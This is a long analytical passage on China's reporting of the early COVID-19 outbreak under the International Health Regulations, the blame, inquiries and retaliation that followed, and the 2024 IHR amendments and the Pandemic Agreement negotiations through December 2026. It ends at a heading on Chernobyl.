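According to China's official record, the first patient fell ill in Wuhan on 8 December 2019. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) says that on 24 December doctors there sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to treatment. The US Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) cites reports in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that several commercial laboratories told Wuhan hospitals they had found a new coronavirus, from the same family as the SARS virus. One company had reportedly sequenced the virus's genome by 26 December.

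On 27 December Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another Wuhan hospital, told her superiors about three members of one family who had the same illness. She later explained that they were unlikely to have all fallen ill unless it was infectious.

On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause in people linked to a seafood market. Internet users leaked the notices within minutes. A laboratory report positive for SARS also spread online that night. Ai Fen, who ran emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, had sent it to colleagues, and Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, had passed it to former classmates.

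WHO heard about the outbreak the next day by three routes, and none of them was a notification from the Chinese government. WHO's China office saw a public bulletin from the city commission describing 27 cases. WHO's headquarters picked up a translated news report on ProMED-mail. Taiwan's disease control agency, which had also seen the news, emailed WHO through the IHR reporting system to ask for details. A team from the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, arrived in Wuhan the same day, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*, so the national government knew by 31 December at the latest.

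According to WHO's timeline (2020), WHO asked China for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. China replied on 3 January with information on 44 cases. On 5 January WHO sent the details to all governments through its secure website and published a notice for everyone else.

WHO's early statements made it hard to tell that China had not come forward on its own. A WHO tweet on 4 January said that China "has reported" the cluster, and the notice of 5 January said only that WHO's China office "was informed". WHO revised its account that summer, after President Trump had accused it of being complacent towards Beijing. The new account, covered in Medical Xpress' *WHO says first alerted to virus by its office, not China* (2020), made clear that the first alert had come from WHO's own staff.

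### What China learned in January, and when it told others

The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced almost all of the virus's genome on 2 January. China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) did the same on 3 January, according to a journal article co-written by its experts, although official timelines give 7 January. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen of Fudan University in Shanghai finished on 5 January and posted its sequence on an open website on 11 January, before any other group. China CDC and two other Chinese teams shared theirs later that day, and WHO announced that it had received sequences from the Chinese authorities. The next day, the Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

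WHO learned only on 9 January that the cause was a new coronavirus. China's government says it identified the virus on 8 January and briefed WHO the next day, but test results from commercial laboratories had indicated a coronavirus almost two weeks earlier.

Information about how the disease spread took longer to come out. Medical staff in Wuhan had begun to fall ill with similar symptoms in December. Yet WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), a notice dated 12 January and based on information from Beijing, reported no infections among health workers and no clear evidence that people were infecting one another. It also described WHO as "reassured" by the quality of China's investigation. That day Li Wenliang entered hospital with symptoms of the disease, and he died of it on 7 February, aged 33. Investigators later found that a patient who had surgery at another Wuhan hospital on 7 January had infected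 14 members of staff.

On 14 January, national health officials warned colleagues of a major public health event in a closed conference call, but they did not give the public a similar warning for another six days. Around the same time, a National Health Commission official told visiting experts from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan that limited spread between people could not be ruled out. WHO's messages on 14 January were inconsistent. At a press briefing it said limited human-to-human spread was possible, while on Twitter it repeated the preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence of such spread.

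Wuhan's case numbers made the outbreak look as if it had stopped. The city reported 59 cases on 5 January, issued no updates during a political meeting from 6 to 10 January, and then lowered the total to 41, where it stayed until 16 January, during a second political meeting. Some of this may be innocent. Chinese scientists did not have a specific test until about 10 January, and the city may have dropped patients whose infection it could not confirm. It is harder to explain why the total stayed at 41 for days after the test became available, especially since Thailand had confirmed the infection in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January.

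WHO's regional office said on 19 January that there was evidence of limited spread between people. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Keqiang issued their first public instructions on the epidemic the same day, and three days later the authorities locked down Wuhan.

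WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern. Several members thought they had too little information to give a yes-or-no answer. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then travelled to Beijing, reconvened the committee and declared the emergency on 30 January. By then, 18 countries outside China had a total of 98 cases.

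### The sequence against the 2005 time limits

| Step | What happened | What the Regulations required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | China gave WHO its first information on 3 January, after WHO had asked | Assessment within 48 hours, then notification within 24 hours | Close to the limit, but China did not act on its own initiative |
| Verification | WHO asked on 1, 2 and 3 January, and China answered on 3 January | A reply or acknowledgement within 24 hours | On time or about a day late, depending on which request counts |
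| Identity of the virus | Laboratories found a coronavirus in late December, and WHO learned of it on 9 January | Timely and accurate details, with laboratory results where possible | Late |
| Gene sequence | A state institute had it by 2 January, and a university team published first on 11 January | No explicit duty to share sequences | Nine days' delay, arguably a breach |
| Spread between people | A doctor suspected it on 27 December, and China confirmed it on 20 January | Timely information on conditions affecting the spread | Late |
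| Emergency declaration | The committee split on 23 January, and Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January | No fixed deadline | Slow, but within the rules |

China has a better defence on the first step than many of its critics allow. If the national government learned of the outbreak on 31 December, it had until 2 January to assess it and until 3 January to notify WHO. If Zhang Jixian's report had reached Beijing the day she made it, the deadline for notifying WHO would have been 30 December, although three sick relatives alone would hardly have met the Annex 2 test. China was therefore at most about four days late, and possibly not late at all.

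The positive SARS result complicates this defence, because a government must notify WHO of even one case of SARS. Officials could not have dismissed the event as ordinary, although they could reasonably have wanted to confirm the result first. The virus turned out to be a relative of the SARS virus.

Whether China notified WHO at all is also doubtful. China answered WHO's questions, but that may not satisfy its separate duty to report the outbreak unprompted. The Congressional Research Service concluded that China "may not have proactively notified" WHO. Any failure to notify made little practical difference here, because WHO had the city's bulletin within hours, but it would have mattered much more if nobody had leaked the notices.

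Whether China replied late depends on what WHO asked for on 1 January. Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, described it as a formal request for verification, in which case the answer was due on 2 January. The Independent Panel describes it as a request for further information and dates the formal verification request to 3 January, the day China answered. Ryan also said governments had 24 to 48 hours to respond, but the Regulations allow only 24.

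### What the reviews of 2021 found

The Assembly ordered a review of the response in May 2020, and two bodies began work that September. The Independent Panel studied the international response as a whole. The second body was to examine how the Regulations had worked and whether governments had acted on earlier reviews, according to WHO's *Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health Regulations (2005)*.

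The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response said it did not intend to assign blame. It praised Wuhan's doctors for noticing the clusters, sending samples and alerting the local authorities. Its interim report, summarised in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*, was more critical of officials and found that local and national authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January. In a companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the panel concluded that information about cases had not been available quickly enough and that some reporting requirements were too vague. It did not find that China had broken the Regulations.

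The panel put much of the blame on the Regulations. It called them a conservative instrument that constrains rapid action, because WHO has to follow confidentiality and verification procedures while news and viruses travel much faster. In its 2021 report, the Review Committee instead found most of the rules sound and blamed poor compliance, especially governments' failure to prepare. It also proposed that WHO issue a lower-level alert for events that were not yet emergencies, which would have given the divided committee of 22 January a third choice.

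Each explanation fits part of the record. A clearer rule on sharing genetic sequences would have left China less room to argue over the days before 11 January. Redrafting the rules would not have improved the reporting of health workers' infections, because Article 6 already required accurate information.

The panel also thought WHO had been too cautious. WHO had warned that human-to-human spread was possible and had advised hospitals to take precautions, but it kept reporting that the evidence was not definitive. The panel argued that with a new respiratory virus, WHO could have told governments to assume such spread until the evidence showed otherwise. It judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. According to Tandon's report for Tribune News Service, a chronology published in *The Lancet* that November also listed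 notification, the confirmation of human-to-human spread and the emergency declaration among the steps that could have been faster.

An earlier declaration might not have achieved much. According to the panel, most governments did little from 30 January until March, when many of their hospitals were already filling up. It called February 2020 "a lost month". Some governments did not understand the threat, and others thought they would lose less by waiting than by acting.

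WHO also depended on China for access. It did not reach an agreement to visit Wuhan until 15 January, and its staff spent just two days there. On 29 January Tedros publicly praised China's efforts and transparency, whereas Brundtland had criticised China during the SARS epidemic. His praise may have helped secure the larger international mission that went to China in February, but it also gave WHO's critics their best evidence that WHO was too close to Beijing.

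### What China concealed, and what was only late

The clearest concealment took place in Wuhan, where police reprimanded at least eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak. They reprimanded Li Wenliang on 3 January, the day China answered WHO. Li had told his classmates that the disease was SARS, so the police could claim that his message was false. But the warning was largely right, and the city had already alerted its hospitals to a dangerous pneumonia.

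The conference call of 14 January is the strongest evidence against the national government. Officials thought the danger serious enough to alert health departments across the country, but did not share that assessment with the public until 20 January. This was concealment, because people in Wuhan and abroad needed the information. It was only partial, because a commission official had told the visiting experts that the disease might be spreading between people.

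The statement that no health workers had fallen ill was false, but it is unclear who knew this. Hospital managers must have known that staff were sick. The National Health Commission may have knowingly misled WHO, or it may have repeated what Wuhan had told it, as the health minister may have repeated Beijing's figures in 2003. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on national television that the law had prevented him from releasing information without permission from above. As in 2003, the Party punished mainly local leaders. In February it removed the party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei Province and the province's two most senior health officials.

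China was late to identify the virus and release its genome, but the evidence does not establish that anyone delayed either step to deceive. Scientists may have wanted to check their results or publish them in a journal first. The closure of Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory suggests that officials wanted to control the release, but the South China Morning Post, which first reported the closure, could not determine whether it was a response to his publishing the genome.

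China rejects all of these criticisms. A government white paper, *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (State Council Information Office of China, 2025), describes China's reporting as timely, open and transparent and claims that the country fully met its IHR obligations. According to the paper's chronology, Wuhan began releasing information on 31 December and China began regular updates to WHO on 3 January. Both dates are accurate, but a bulletin on a city website is not a notification to WHO, and regular updates are of limited use if they leave out infected doctors and nurses.

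### Accusation: Washington and Beijing

Once the pandemic reached other countries, people rarely made these distinctions in public. In March 2020 Trump began using the name "Chinese virus". That month the US Secretary of State pressed the other G7 foreign ministers to adopt the name "Wuhan virus". They refused, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. Using these names blamed China for having the outbreak rather than for hiding it.

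American officials also accused China of concealment and had better grounds for that accusation. In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo complained that China was still refusing to share virus samples and details of the December patients. The duty to report covered the patients' details but not the samples.

The accusations later centred on where the virus came from. In April 2025, the White House launched a website attributing the virus to a Chinese laboratory leak. Beijing replied twelve days later with its white paper, which suggested that the virus may have come from the United States (Free Malaysia Today, *Beijing says Covid-19 originated in US in response to Trump's claim*, 2025). The virus's origin has little bearing on whether China reported on time, because the duty to notify is the same whether a virus escapes from a laboratory or comes from an animal.

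The white paper also accused the United States of concealment, alleging that it had failed to share information about human cases of avian influenza in late 2024 and had then cut its reporting channels to WHO. By 2025, each government was accusing the other of the kind of concealment that the 2005 Regulations were meant to prevent.

### Inquiry: from Australia's call to WHO's expert report

In April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the origins and early handling of the pandemic and argued that WHO should not run it. China treated the proposal as an attack.

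A month later, China joined a consensus on a milder version. On 19 May 2020 the World Health Assembly adopted resolution WHA73.1, which the European Union had drafted and more than 130 countries sponsored. The Assembly asked the Director-General to begin an "impartial, independent and comprehensive evaluation" of the international response. This was easier for Beijing to accept because the resolution did not blame any country and dealt mainly with the response that WHO had coordinated. On 18 May, Xi had told the Assembly that China would support a review once the pandemic was under control. When Australian politicians called the resolution a vindication, China's embassy in Canberra ridiculed them.

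The same resolution asked WHO to help find the animal source of the virus. In early 2021, 17 Chinese and 17 international experts spent 28 days on a joint study in Wuhan. They ranked the possible routes by likelihood and rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros responded that the question needed more investigation, and WHO set up a permanent expert group to continue the work.

The group's assessment, published in June 2025, found that most of the available evidence favoured spread from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of work and safety at the city's laboratories. Two months earlier, China's white paper had declared that the part of the study conducted in China was finished.

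The inquiry into the response dealt mostly with institutions and could draw on WHO's own records, and it produced two detailed reports within a year. The inquiry into origins was still incomplete after five years. It needed evidence that only China held, and under the Regulations China could refuse to provide it.

### Legal claims: Missouri's judgment

Missouri sued China in US federal court in April 2020, accusing it of causing the pandemic, hiding it and hoarding protective equipment. Foreign states are generally immune from such suits, and in 2024 an appeals court allowed only the hoarding claim to continue, because buying masks and gloves could count as commercial activity.

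China never appeared in court, and on 7 March 2025 the judge ordered it to pay 24.49 billion US dollars plus interest. The State Council Information Office called the case a politically motivated farce and said China would never accept the judgment.

The judge concluded that China had misled the world about the disease while it bought up supplies, but he heard no evidence from the other side. He did not rule on whether China had met its duty to notify WHO. Reader's proposed tribunal would have required an examination of what officials knew, but Missouri won its award without one.

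Collecting the money may be difficult. Missouri has said it will try to seize Chinese assets in the United States. In December 2025 the state's attorney general disclosed that the city of Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sued Missouri in a Wuhan court, seeking an apology and about $50 billion for damage to their reputations.

### Retaliation: Australian exports and the US withdrawal from WHO

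A week after Payne's call for an inquiry, China's ambassador in Canberra suggested in a newspaper interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May 2020 China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed duties of 80.5 per cent on Australian barley. Over the following months it put heavy duties on wine and blocked or discouraged imports of coal, lobster and timber.

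China gave technical reasons for each measure, such as unfair pricing or faulty labels. Its investigation into barley had begun in 2018, and the two governments were already in dispute over Chinese telecoms equipment and political interference. The inquiry was therefore not the only cause, but it very likely played a part, given the ambassador's warning and how quickly the measures followed. China lifted the barley duties in August 2023 and the wine duties in March 2024, and it let lobster back in at the end of 2024. By then Australia had a new government, which had softened its tone towards Beijing.

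These measures punished a country for asking questions about an outbreak. The 2005 Regulations do not protect against that, because they limit only trade restrictions that governments justify on health grounds, and China did not present its import duties as health measures.

The United States retaliated against WHO. President Trump suspended American funding in April 2020. In May he gave WHO 30 days to demonstrate its independence from China, but announced before the deadline that the United States would leave. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021. Trump ordered a new one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and cited WHO's handling of the pandemic and its failure to show independence from member states. After the required year's notice, the United States left on 22 January 2026.

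The Independent Panel had criticized WHO's caution, but WHO had asked China about the outbreak within a day of hearing of it and had alerted every government by 5 January. The American withdrawal deprived WHO of its largest funder but did not penalize China, which remained a member. In May 2025, during the notice period, China pledged 500 million dollars to WHO over five years.

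## The rules agreed after COVID-19: the 2024 amendments and the 2025 Pandemic Agreement

While these disputes continued, governments amended the 2005 Regulations in June 2024 and adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. The amendments left the duty to notify almost unchanged. The Agreement still has no legal force, because governments have not settled what countries should receive in return for sharing dangerous pathogens and their gene sequences.

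### Two tracks, 2020–2022

The European Union began promoting a pandemic treaty in late 2020. Supporters argued that it would get the attention of heads of government and bring issues such as fair access to vaccines under one set of rules. The United States preferred to amend the Regulations. Its Secretary of State wrote in a medical journal in 2021 that a new treaty might take years, while stronger Regulations could make a difference sooner.

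China also opposed the treaty idea at a meeting in September 2021, according to unnamed sources cited in *The Road to IHR Reform* (2026), a collection of articles by Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. If the sources are right, the United States and China both opposed a treaty while they were arguing over where the virus came from.

At a special session that opened on 29 November 2021, the World Health Assembly set up an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body to draft the treaty.

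In December 2021 the United States invited other governments to discuss changes to three articles of the Regulations, and in January 2022 it formally proposed changes to thirteen. Fletcher (2022), in *United States Fast Tracks Proposal to Change WHO Rules*, explained that the US government did not want to wait for an elaborate treaty.

In May 2022 the World Health Assembly adopted only the procedural part of the American package. Its *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022) shortened the time states would have to reject later amendments. The Assembly gave the rest of the package to a working group and invited other governments to propose amendments. Sixteen submissions arrived, four on behalf of groups of states. They contained more than 300 proposed amendments, according to Think Global Health, a health policy website. China does not appear on WHO's published list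 of the states that made submissions.

### What the United States proposed

WHO's *Proposal for amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022) contains the full text of the American proposal, which addressed most of the complaints about the first weeks of COVID-19. A government would have had 48 hours to assess an event after its focal point received the relevant information, and then the existing 24 hours to notify WHO. The details it sent afterwards would have included genetic sequence data where possible. WHO would have had 24 hours to ask a government about an unofficial report and 24 hours to offer help.

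If a government refused WHO's offer or did not reply within 48 hours, WHO would have had to share its information with other states immediately. The 2005 text allowed WHO to share information after a refusal but set no time limit, so a government could delay the sharing by not replying.

The Director-General could have issued an "intermediate public health alert" at any time for an event that fell short of an emergency, much as the Review Committee had suggested in 2021.

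The proposal on site visits would have required a government only to make "reasonable efforts", within its own law, to give experts short-term access to relevant sites, and to explain any refusal. It would have applied only after WHO had declared an emergency, which in 2020 happened on 30 January, a week after the authorities locked down Wuhan.

Finally, the United States wanted a Compliance Committee of 36 government experts, six from each WHO region. It would have met three times a year, considered complaints that states were breaking the rules, and reported its concerns to the Assembly. It would have needed a country's consent to gather information there, and it could not have imposed penalties.

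The final text is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). The table compares it with the American proposals.

| American proposal, January 2022 | Amended Regulations, June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Governments must assess events within 48 hours | Article 6 still has no deadline for assessment |
| Follow-up reports include gene sequences where possible | Article 6 still does not mention sequences |
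| WHO must request verification within 24 hours of an unofficial report | WHO has no deadline |
| WHO must share information at once if a government has not accepted help within 48 hours | WHO "should" share it after a refusal if the risk is great enough, with no time limit |
| WHO may share a government's own reports whenever other states need them to assess their risk | The old limits on sharing remain |
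| The Director-General may issue an intermediate alert | No intermediate alert, but a new top level called a "pandemic emergency" |
| Governments make reasonable efforts to admit experts to relevant sites, and explain refusals | WHO may still only offer to help with on-site assessments |
| A Compliance Committee considers complaints about breaches | A committee of all parties promotes learning and cooperation |

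### Why the stricter proposals failed

Third World Network describes the talks as divided between rich countries, which mainly wanted more information about outbreaks, and developing countries, which wanted access to health products and money. Ramakrishnan complained in December 2021 that the first American draft ignored equity.

Developing countries had a reasonable objection to the American package. Many outbreaks begin in poorer countries, so new reporting deadlines would have placed a heavy burden on them. Yet the 2005 Regulations did not guarantee them access to the vaccines that their information helped to produce. By October 2021, high-income countries had vaccinated 68 per cent of their people against COVID-19, while only 2.31 per cent of people in low-income countries had received one dose or more.

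This does not fully explain what happened to the 48-hour limit, because India, Malaysia and Russia had proposed it too. In 2023 the negotiators moved the proposals on surveillance and the intermediate alert into informal meetings, which makes the objections of individual governments hard to trace. The talks also aimed for consensus, so a deadline with support on both sides could still fail if a few governments disliked it, or if others withheld their agreement to get something else in return.

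The working group reached a tentative agreement on the amendments on 18 May 2024, but parts of the package were unfinished when the Assembly opened on 27 May. A drafting group completed the package there, and the Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June, the last day of the meeting.

Developing countries got some of what they wanted. The amended Regulations include equity and solidarity among their principles, require WHO to help remove barriers to health products during an emergency, and establish a mechanism to find money for poorer countries. The duties on other governments are weaker, because they must support fair access only "subject to applicable law and available resources", which gives them wide discretion over how much they do.

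### Whether the amendments repaired the fault

The 2024 amendments do little about the main complaints against China: that it waited for WHO to ask about the outbreak, released the genome late, withheld evidence of spread between people and refused to provide information about the virus's origin.

A 48-hour limit would have changed little in 2020, since China first gave WHO information roughly three days after national officials are known to have learned of the outbreak. The proposal on gene sequences mattered more, given the nine-day delay in publishing the genome. The American wording still contained "where possible", but it would have made it much harder for a government to argue that it did not have to report a sequence.

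The evidence of spread between people is a different kind of problem, because the 2005 Regulations already required China to report it. Governments could have fixed this only by making a breach more likely to be discovered or its consequences more serious. The Compliance Committee might have helped a little, because other governments could have brought complaints to it and the Assembly would have heard about them every year.

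The committee that governments created instead must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way and will meet at least once every two years. Think Global Health points out that the Regulations already had several review processes of this kind, and that governments mostly broke the rules for political reasons or for lack of money. A forum for exchanging good practice may help with the lack of money, but it will probably do little about concealment.

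The new "pandemic emergency" category does not help with early warning either. To qualify, an event must already be a public health emergency of international concern and require a rapid coordinated response. It must also have spread widely, exceeded the capacity of health systems and caused serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing all three. The Director-General could already declare an emergency over a disease that might become a pandemic. The difficulty in January 2020 was that WHO had no formal warning to give before declaring an emergency.

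One change does go in the direction China's critics wanted. If a government turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is serious, WHO now "should" tell other states what it knows; the previous wording was "may". This makes it a little harder for a Director-General to justify staying silent, but WHO still makes the decision and must take the government's views into account.

Governments also kept WHO's right to use unofficial reports, which is how it learned of the outbreak in Wuhan. After earlier epidemics, some experts had warned against reopening the Regulations because states might remove that right. Think Global Health considers its survival as praiseworthy as anything governments added, which seems right given how many politicians were attacking WHO as a threat to sovereignty at the time. But this means the amendments mostly protected an existing safeguard and did not fix the alleged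 fault.

### Who rejected the amendments

The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025, less than sixteen months after the Assembly adopted them. Eleven members had used the opt-out procedure to reject them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had earlier objected to the shorter timetable, so the amendments were due to take effect for them a year later.

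Not all of these governments objected to what the amendments say. Third World Network reports that Brazil and Germany needed more time for constitutional or parliamentary approval and expected to accept the amendments later. It attributes the Argentine and American rejections to politics.

The American reversal is striking because the United States had started the process and, under President Biden, endorsed the result, as the legal note *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* records. Think Global Health called the amendments a win for American diplomacy because they preserved the reporting duties the United States valued and placed no substantial new burdens on it.

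By 2025 the Trump administration was taking the United States out of WHO. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., presented the rejection of the 2024 amendments as a defence of American sovereignty. There is little support for that argument in the amended regulations, which still define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". The decision fits better with the administration's general hostility to WHO.

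The rejections made little difference to the duty to notify, because the amendments had barely changed it.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The treaty's negotiators were supposed to present a text to the Assembly in May 2024, but they were still divided over equity and money and missed the deadline. The Assembly gave them up to another year, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly agreement reached on wide-ranging, decisive package of amendments* (2024).

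Negotiators agreed on a draft of the Pandemic Agreement on 16 April 2025. Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025) describes it as having 37 articles but still lacking one key element, the system for sharing pathogens and the benefits of using them. On 19 May a committee of the Assembly approved the draft by 124 votes to 0 with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The other 59 of WHO's 194 members neither voted nor abstained. The full Assembly adopted the Agreement by consensus the next day, as WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) reports.

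The United States did not take part in the final negotiations. Matthew Kavanagh, a health policy scholar at Georgetown University, thought its absence might have been for the best, given the administration's attitude to global health work. He also complained that other rich countries had weakened important provisions until they were closer to suggestions than requirements.

The Agreement adds very little on reporting. Article 4 (WHO, 2025) requires each party to plan for preventing and detecting dangerous diseases, taking account of its national circumstances and resources. Each party's plans must help communities report unusual health events, but only to the authorities "within its territory". The article sets no deadline for telling WHO or other governments, and it repeatedly requires consistency with the International Health Regulations, so the duty to notify still comes from those Regulations.

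Article 4 also covers the two main explanations for the origin of COVID-19 without choosing between them. Parties must plan to reduce the risk of diseases passing from animals to people, and to manage biological risks in laboratories. Governments that disagreed about what happened in Wuhan could accept both requirements because the article deals only with future outbreaks. It does not require a country to open its laboratories or markets to an outside inquiry after an outbreak.

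Negotiators also tried to answer critics who saw the treaty as a transfer of power to WHO. One clause denies WHO any authority to change national laws or order measures such as lockdowns, travel bans and vaccine mandates, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*.

### From concealment to fairness

Early in the pandemic, governments argued over whether China had hidden an outbreak. By 2025, they disagreed mainly over who would get vaccines in the next pandemic.

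This dispute predates COVID-19. In 2006, Indonesia stopped sharing influenza samples because it had no assurance of getting the resulting vaccines. During COVID-19, rich countries bought up scarce vaccines. Health Policy Watch's *Developed Countries Propose Hybrid Model Ahead of Pandemic Agreement Talks* treats preventing a repeat of this as a purpose of the new system.

The Agreement still lacks its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), which is supposed to settle the terms of this exchange. Article 12 already says that countries should share pathogens and their genetic sequences rapidly and that others should share the resulting benefits fairly, with both "on an equal footing". Manufacturers that join the system are to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, tests and medicines during a pandemic.

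About 100 low- and middle-income countries want guaranteed access to these products in exchange for rapid sharing, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement on Hold*. China belongs to the 33-member Group for Equity, one of the groups pressing for stronger benefit sharing. In these talks, it is on the side of countries that fear being asked for information without getting enough in return.

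The argument has a sound basis, because a government is more likely to cooperate if it can count on useful help, as the African meningitis reports suggest. At the talks in November 2026, Pakistan likewise said on behalf of WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region that countries will share confidently "when they can see what comes back".

But the benefits would follow from sharing a pathogen, which is a separate step from notifying WHO of an outbreak. Assured access to vaccines could make openness more attractive in general, but it would not compensate a country for the trade and tourism it loses in the first days after a report.

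### The models for the PABS annex

The negotiators spent much of 2026 on two competing designs, the Africa Group's "federated model" and the European Union's "hybrid model". Under both, laboratories would share samples through a network coordinated by WHO. Both would also recognise existing databases of gene sequences, use legally binding contracts, and attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its sequences, so that others could trace where they came from and who had used them.

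They differ mainly over who controls the data. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, sets out how the federated model would work:

1. A laboratory, company or other user registers once with a central catalogue.
2. The catalogue sends the user's request to the country or regional centre that holds the data.
3. The user accepts the holder's terms. A manufacturer must also sign a contract with WHO, under which it donates 10 per cent of any resulting products and supplies another 10 per cent at cost.
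4. The analysis runs where the data are stored, and only the results leave.

Scientists already share sequences on many platforms, some of which require no registration. The hybrid model would bring these platforms under common rules and impose different obligations on different users, depending partly on whether WHO had declared an emergency. The European Union thinks that heavy conditions at the start of research would slow scientists down, burden small companies and encourage users to avoid the system (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

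Developing countries see a loophole in this. A manufacturer that can download a sequence anonymously may be able to make a vaccine without promising anything in return. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network argues that the hybrid model breaks Article 12 because it secures access while leaving the benefits uncertain.

Under the federated model, a government would find it easier to delay the publication of sequences if national centres controlled all access to them. In January 2020 the Shanghai team was able to publish the first genome of the new virus because an open website was available.

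In response to the complaint about speed, the African proposal cites a European genetic data project that covers 22 countries and responds to queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That response time is encouraging, but it does not show how soon a worried government would enter data on a new virus.

Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that works on access to medicines, has proposed separating access to pathogen data from access to pandemic products. Governments would let the data circulate freely, but any manufacturer that wanted to register or sell a pandemic product would first need a binding agreement with WHO on access to it. A company could not avoid this duty by getting the sequence elsewhere. This looks like the best answer to the loophole because it does not depend on controlling information that is easily copied. However, governments with large drug markets would have to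 enforce it against their own suppliers, and countries that provide pathogens would lose the bargaining power that comes from withholding them.

Negotiations over contracts have made some progress. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts for manufacturers, while the European Union and other industrialised countries warned against applying the same requirements to everyone. In May 2026 the Assembly told the negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". The negotiators have not decided whether the annex will contain complete contracts or only minimum terms. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost every regional group that spoke at the opening of the talks in September raised the subject of contracts.

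Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* reports that the European Union has also accepted, to a limited extent, that countries should receive products during emergencies smaller than a pandemic, such as the Ebola epidemic of 2026. This matters to African governments, which face such outbreaks far more often than pandemics.

The annex could still correct one of the faults of 2020 by creating a firm duty to share a dangerous pathogen's sequence quickly, which the 2024 amendments did not do. Ramakrishnan reports that in September the negotiators were discussing what a government must do when it detects such a pathogen. That provision is not settled, and it depends on the bargain over benefits.

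### The position in December 2026

When the Assembly adopted the Agreement in May 2025, it asked for a finished annex within a year. The negotiators missed that deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly extended it to its meeting in May 2027. A special session could have adopted the annex at the end of 2026, but Buder found that people close to the talks thought this unlikely.

The ninth formal session ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the last stage of the treaty talks, joined Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, in leading it. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, again insisted that access and benefits were inseparable and asked for a discussion of the federated model (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

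Nunes said the session had made considerable progress on access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) adds that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 had not produced an agreement, and that more would follow in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments kept May 2027 as their target. That month's World Health Assembly is also due to review how the amended Regulations are working, so governments could revisit the reporting rules then.

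No country can sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2026) calls this arrangement uncommon in international law. Once open for signature, the Agreement still needs 60 ratifications to take effect, which could take years, according to *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025). The Assembly has urged governments to follow the relevant parts voluntarily if a pandemic emergency begins before the Agreement takes effect.

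## Whether blame and rule-making can run side by side

After both SARS and COVID-19, governments accused China of concealment and then adopted new rules together with it. People who cite this as proof that blame and rule-making are compatible may mean any of three claims:

- The weak claim is that both happen in the same years.
- The middle claim is that blame neither delays the rules nor dilutes them.
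- The strong claim is that the rules repair the fault that drew the blame.

Dates alone are enough to check the weak claim. The middle claim is harder to check because it depends on what governments would have agreed to, and when, if no one had been accused. The strong claim depends on whether the same conduct would now break a clear duty. A rule can create such a duty and still fail if governments ignore it.

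The argument that the two are compatible has four premises:

1. New rules followed a concealed event.
2. Blame was present while governments made the rules.
3. Blame did not stop them.
4. The rules addressed the fault.

The first two premises are enough to support the weak claim. The middle claim needs more than the third premise, because countries can agree on rules despite a dispute and the rules can still be late or weak. The strong claim depends on the fourth premise.

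SARS and COVID-19 are a narrow test because both involve the same accused state, the same organisation and versions of the same rules. The Chernobyl nuclear accident is a further test from outside public health.

### Chernobyl and the convention of 1986

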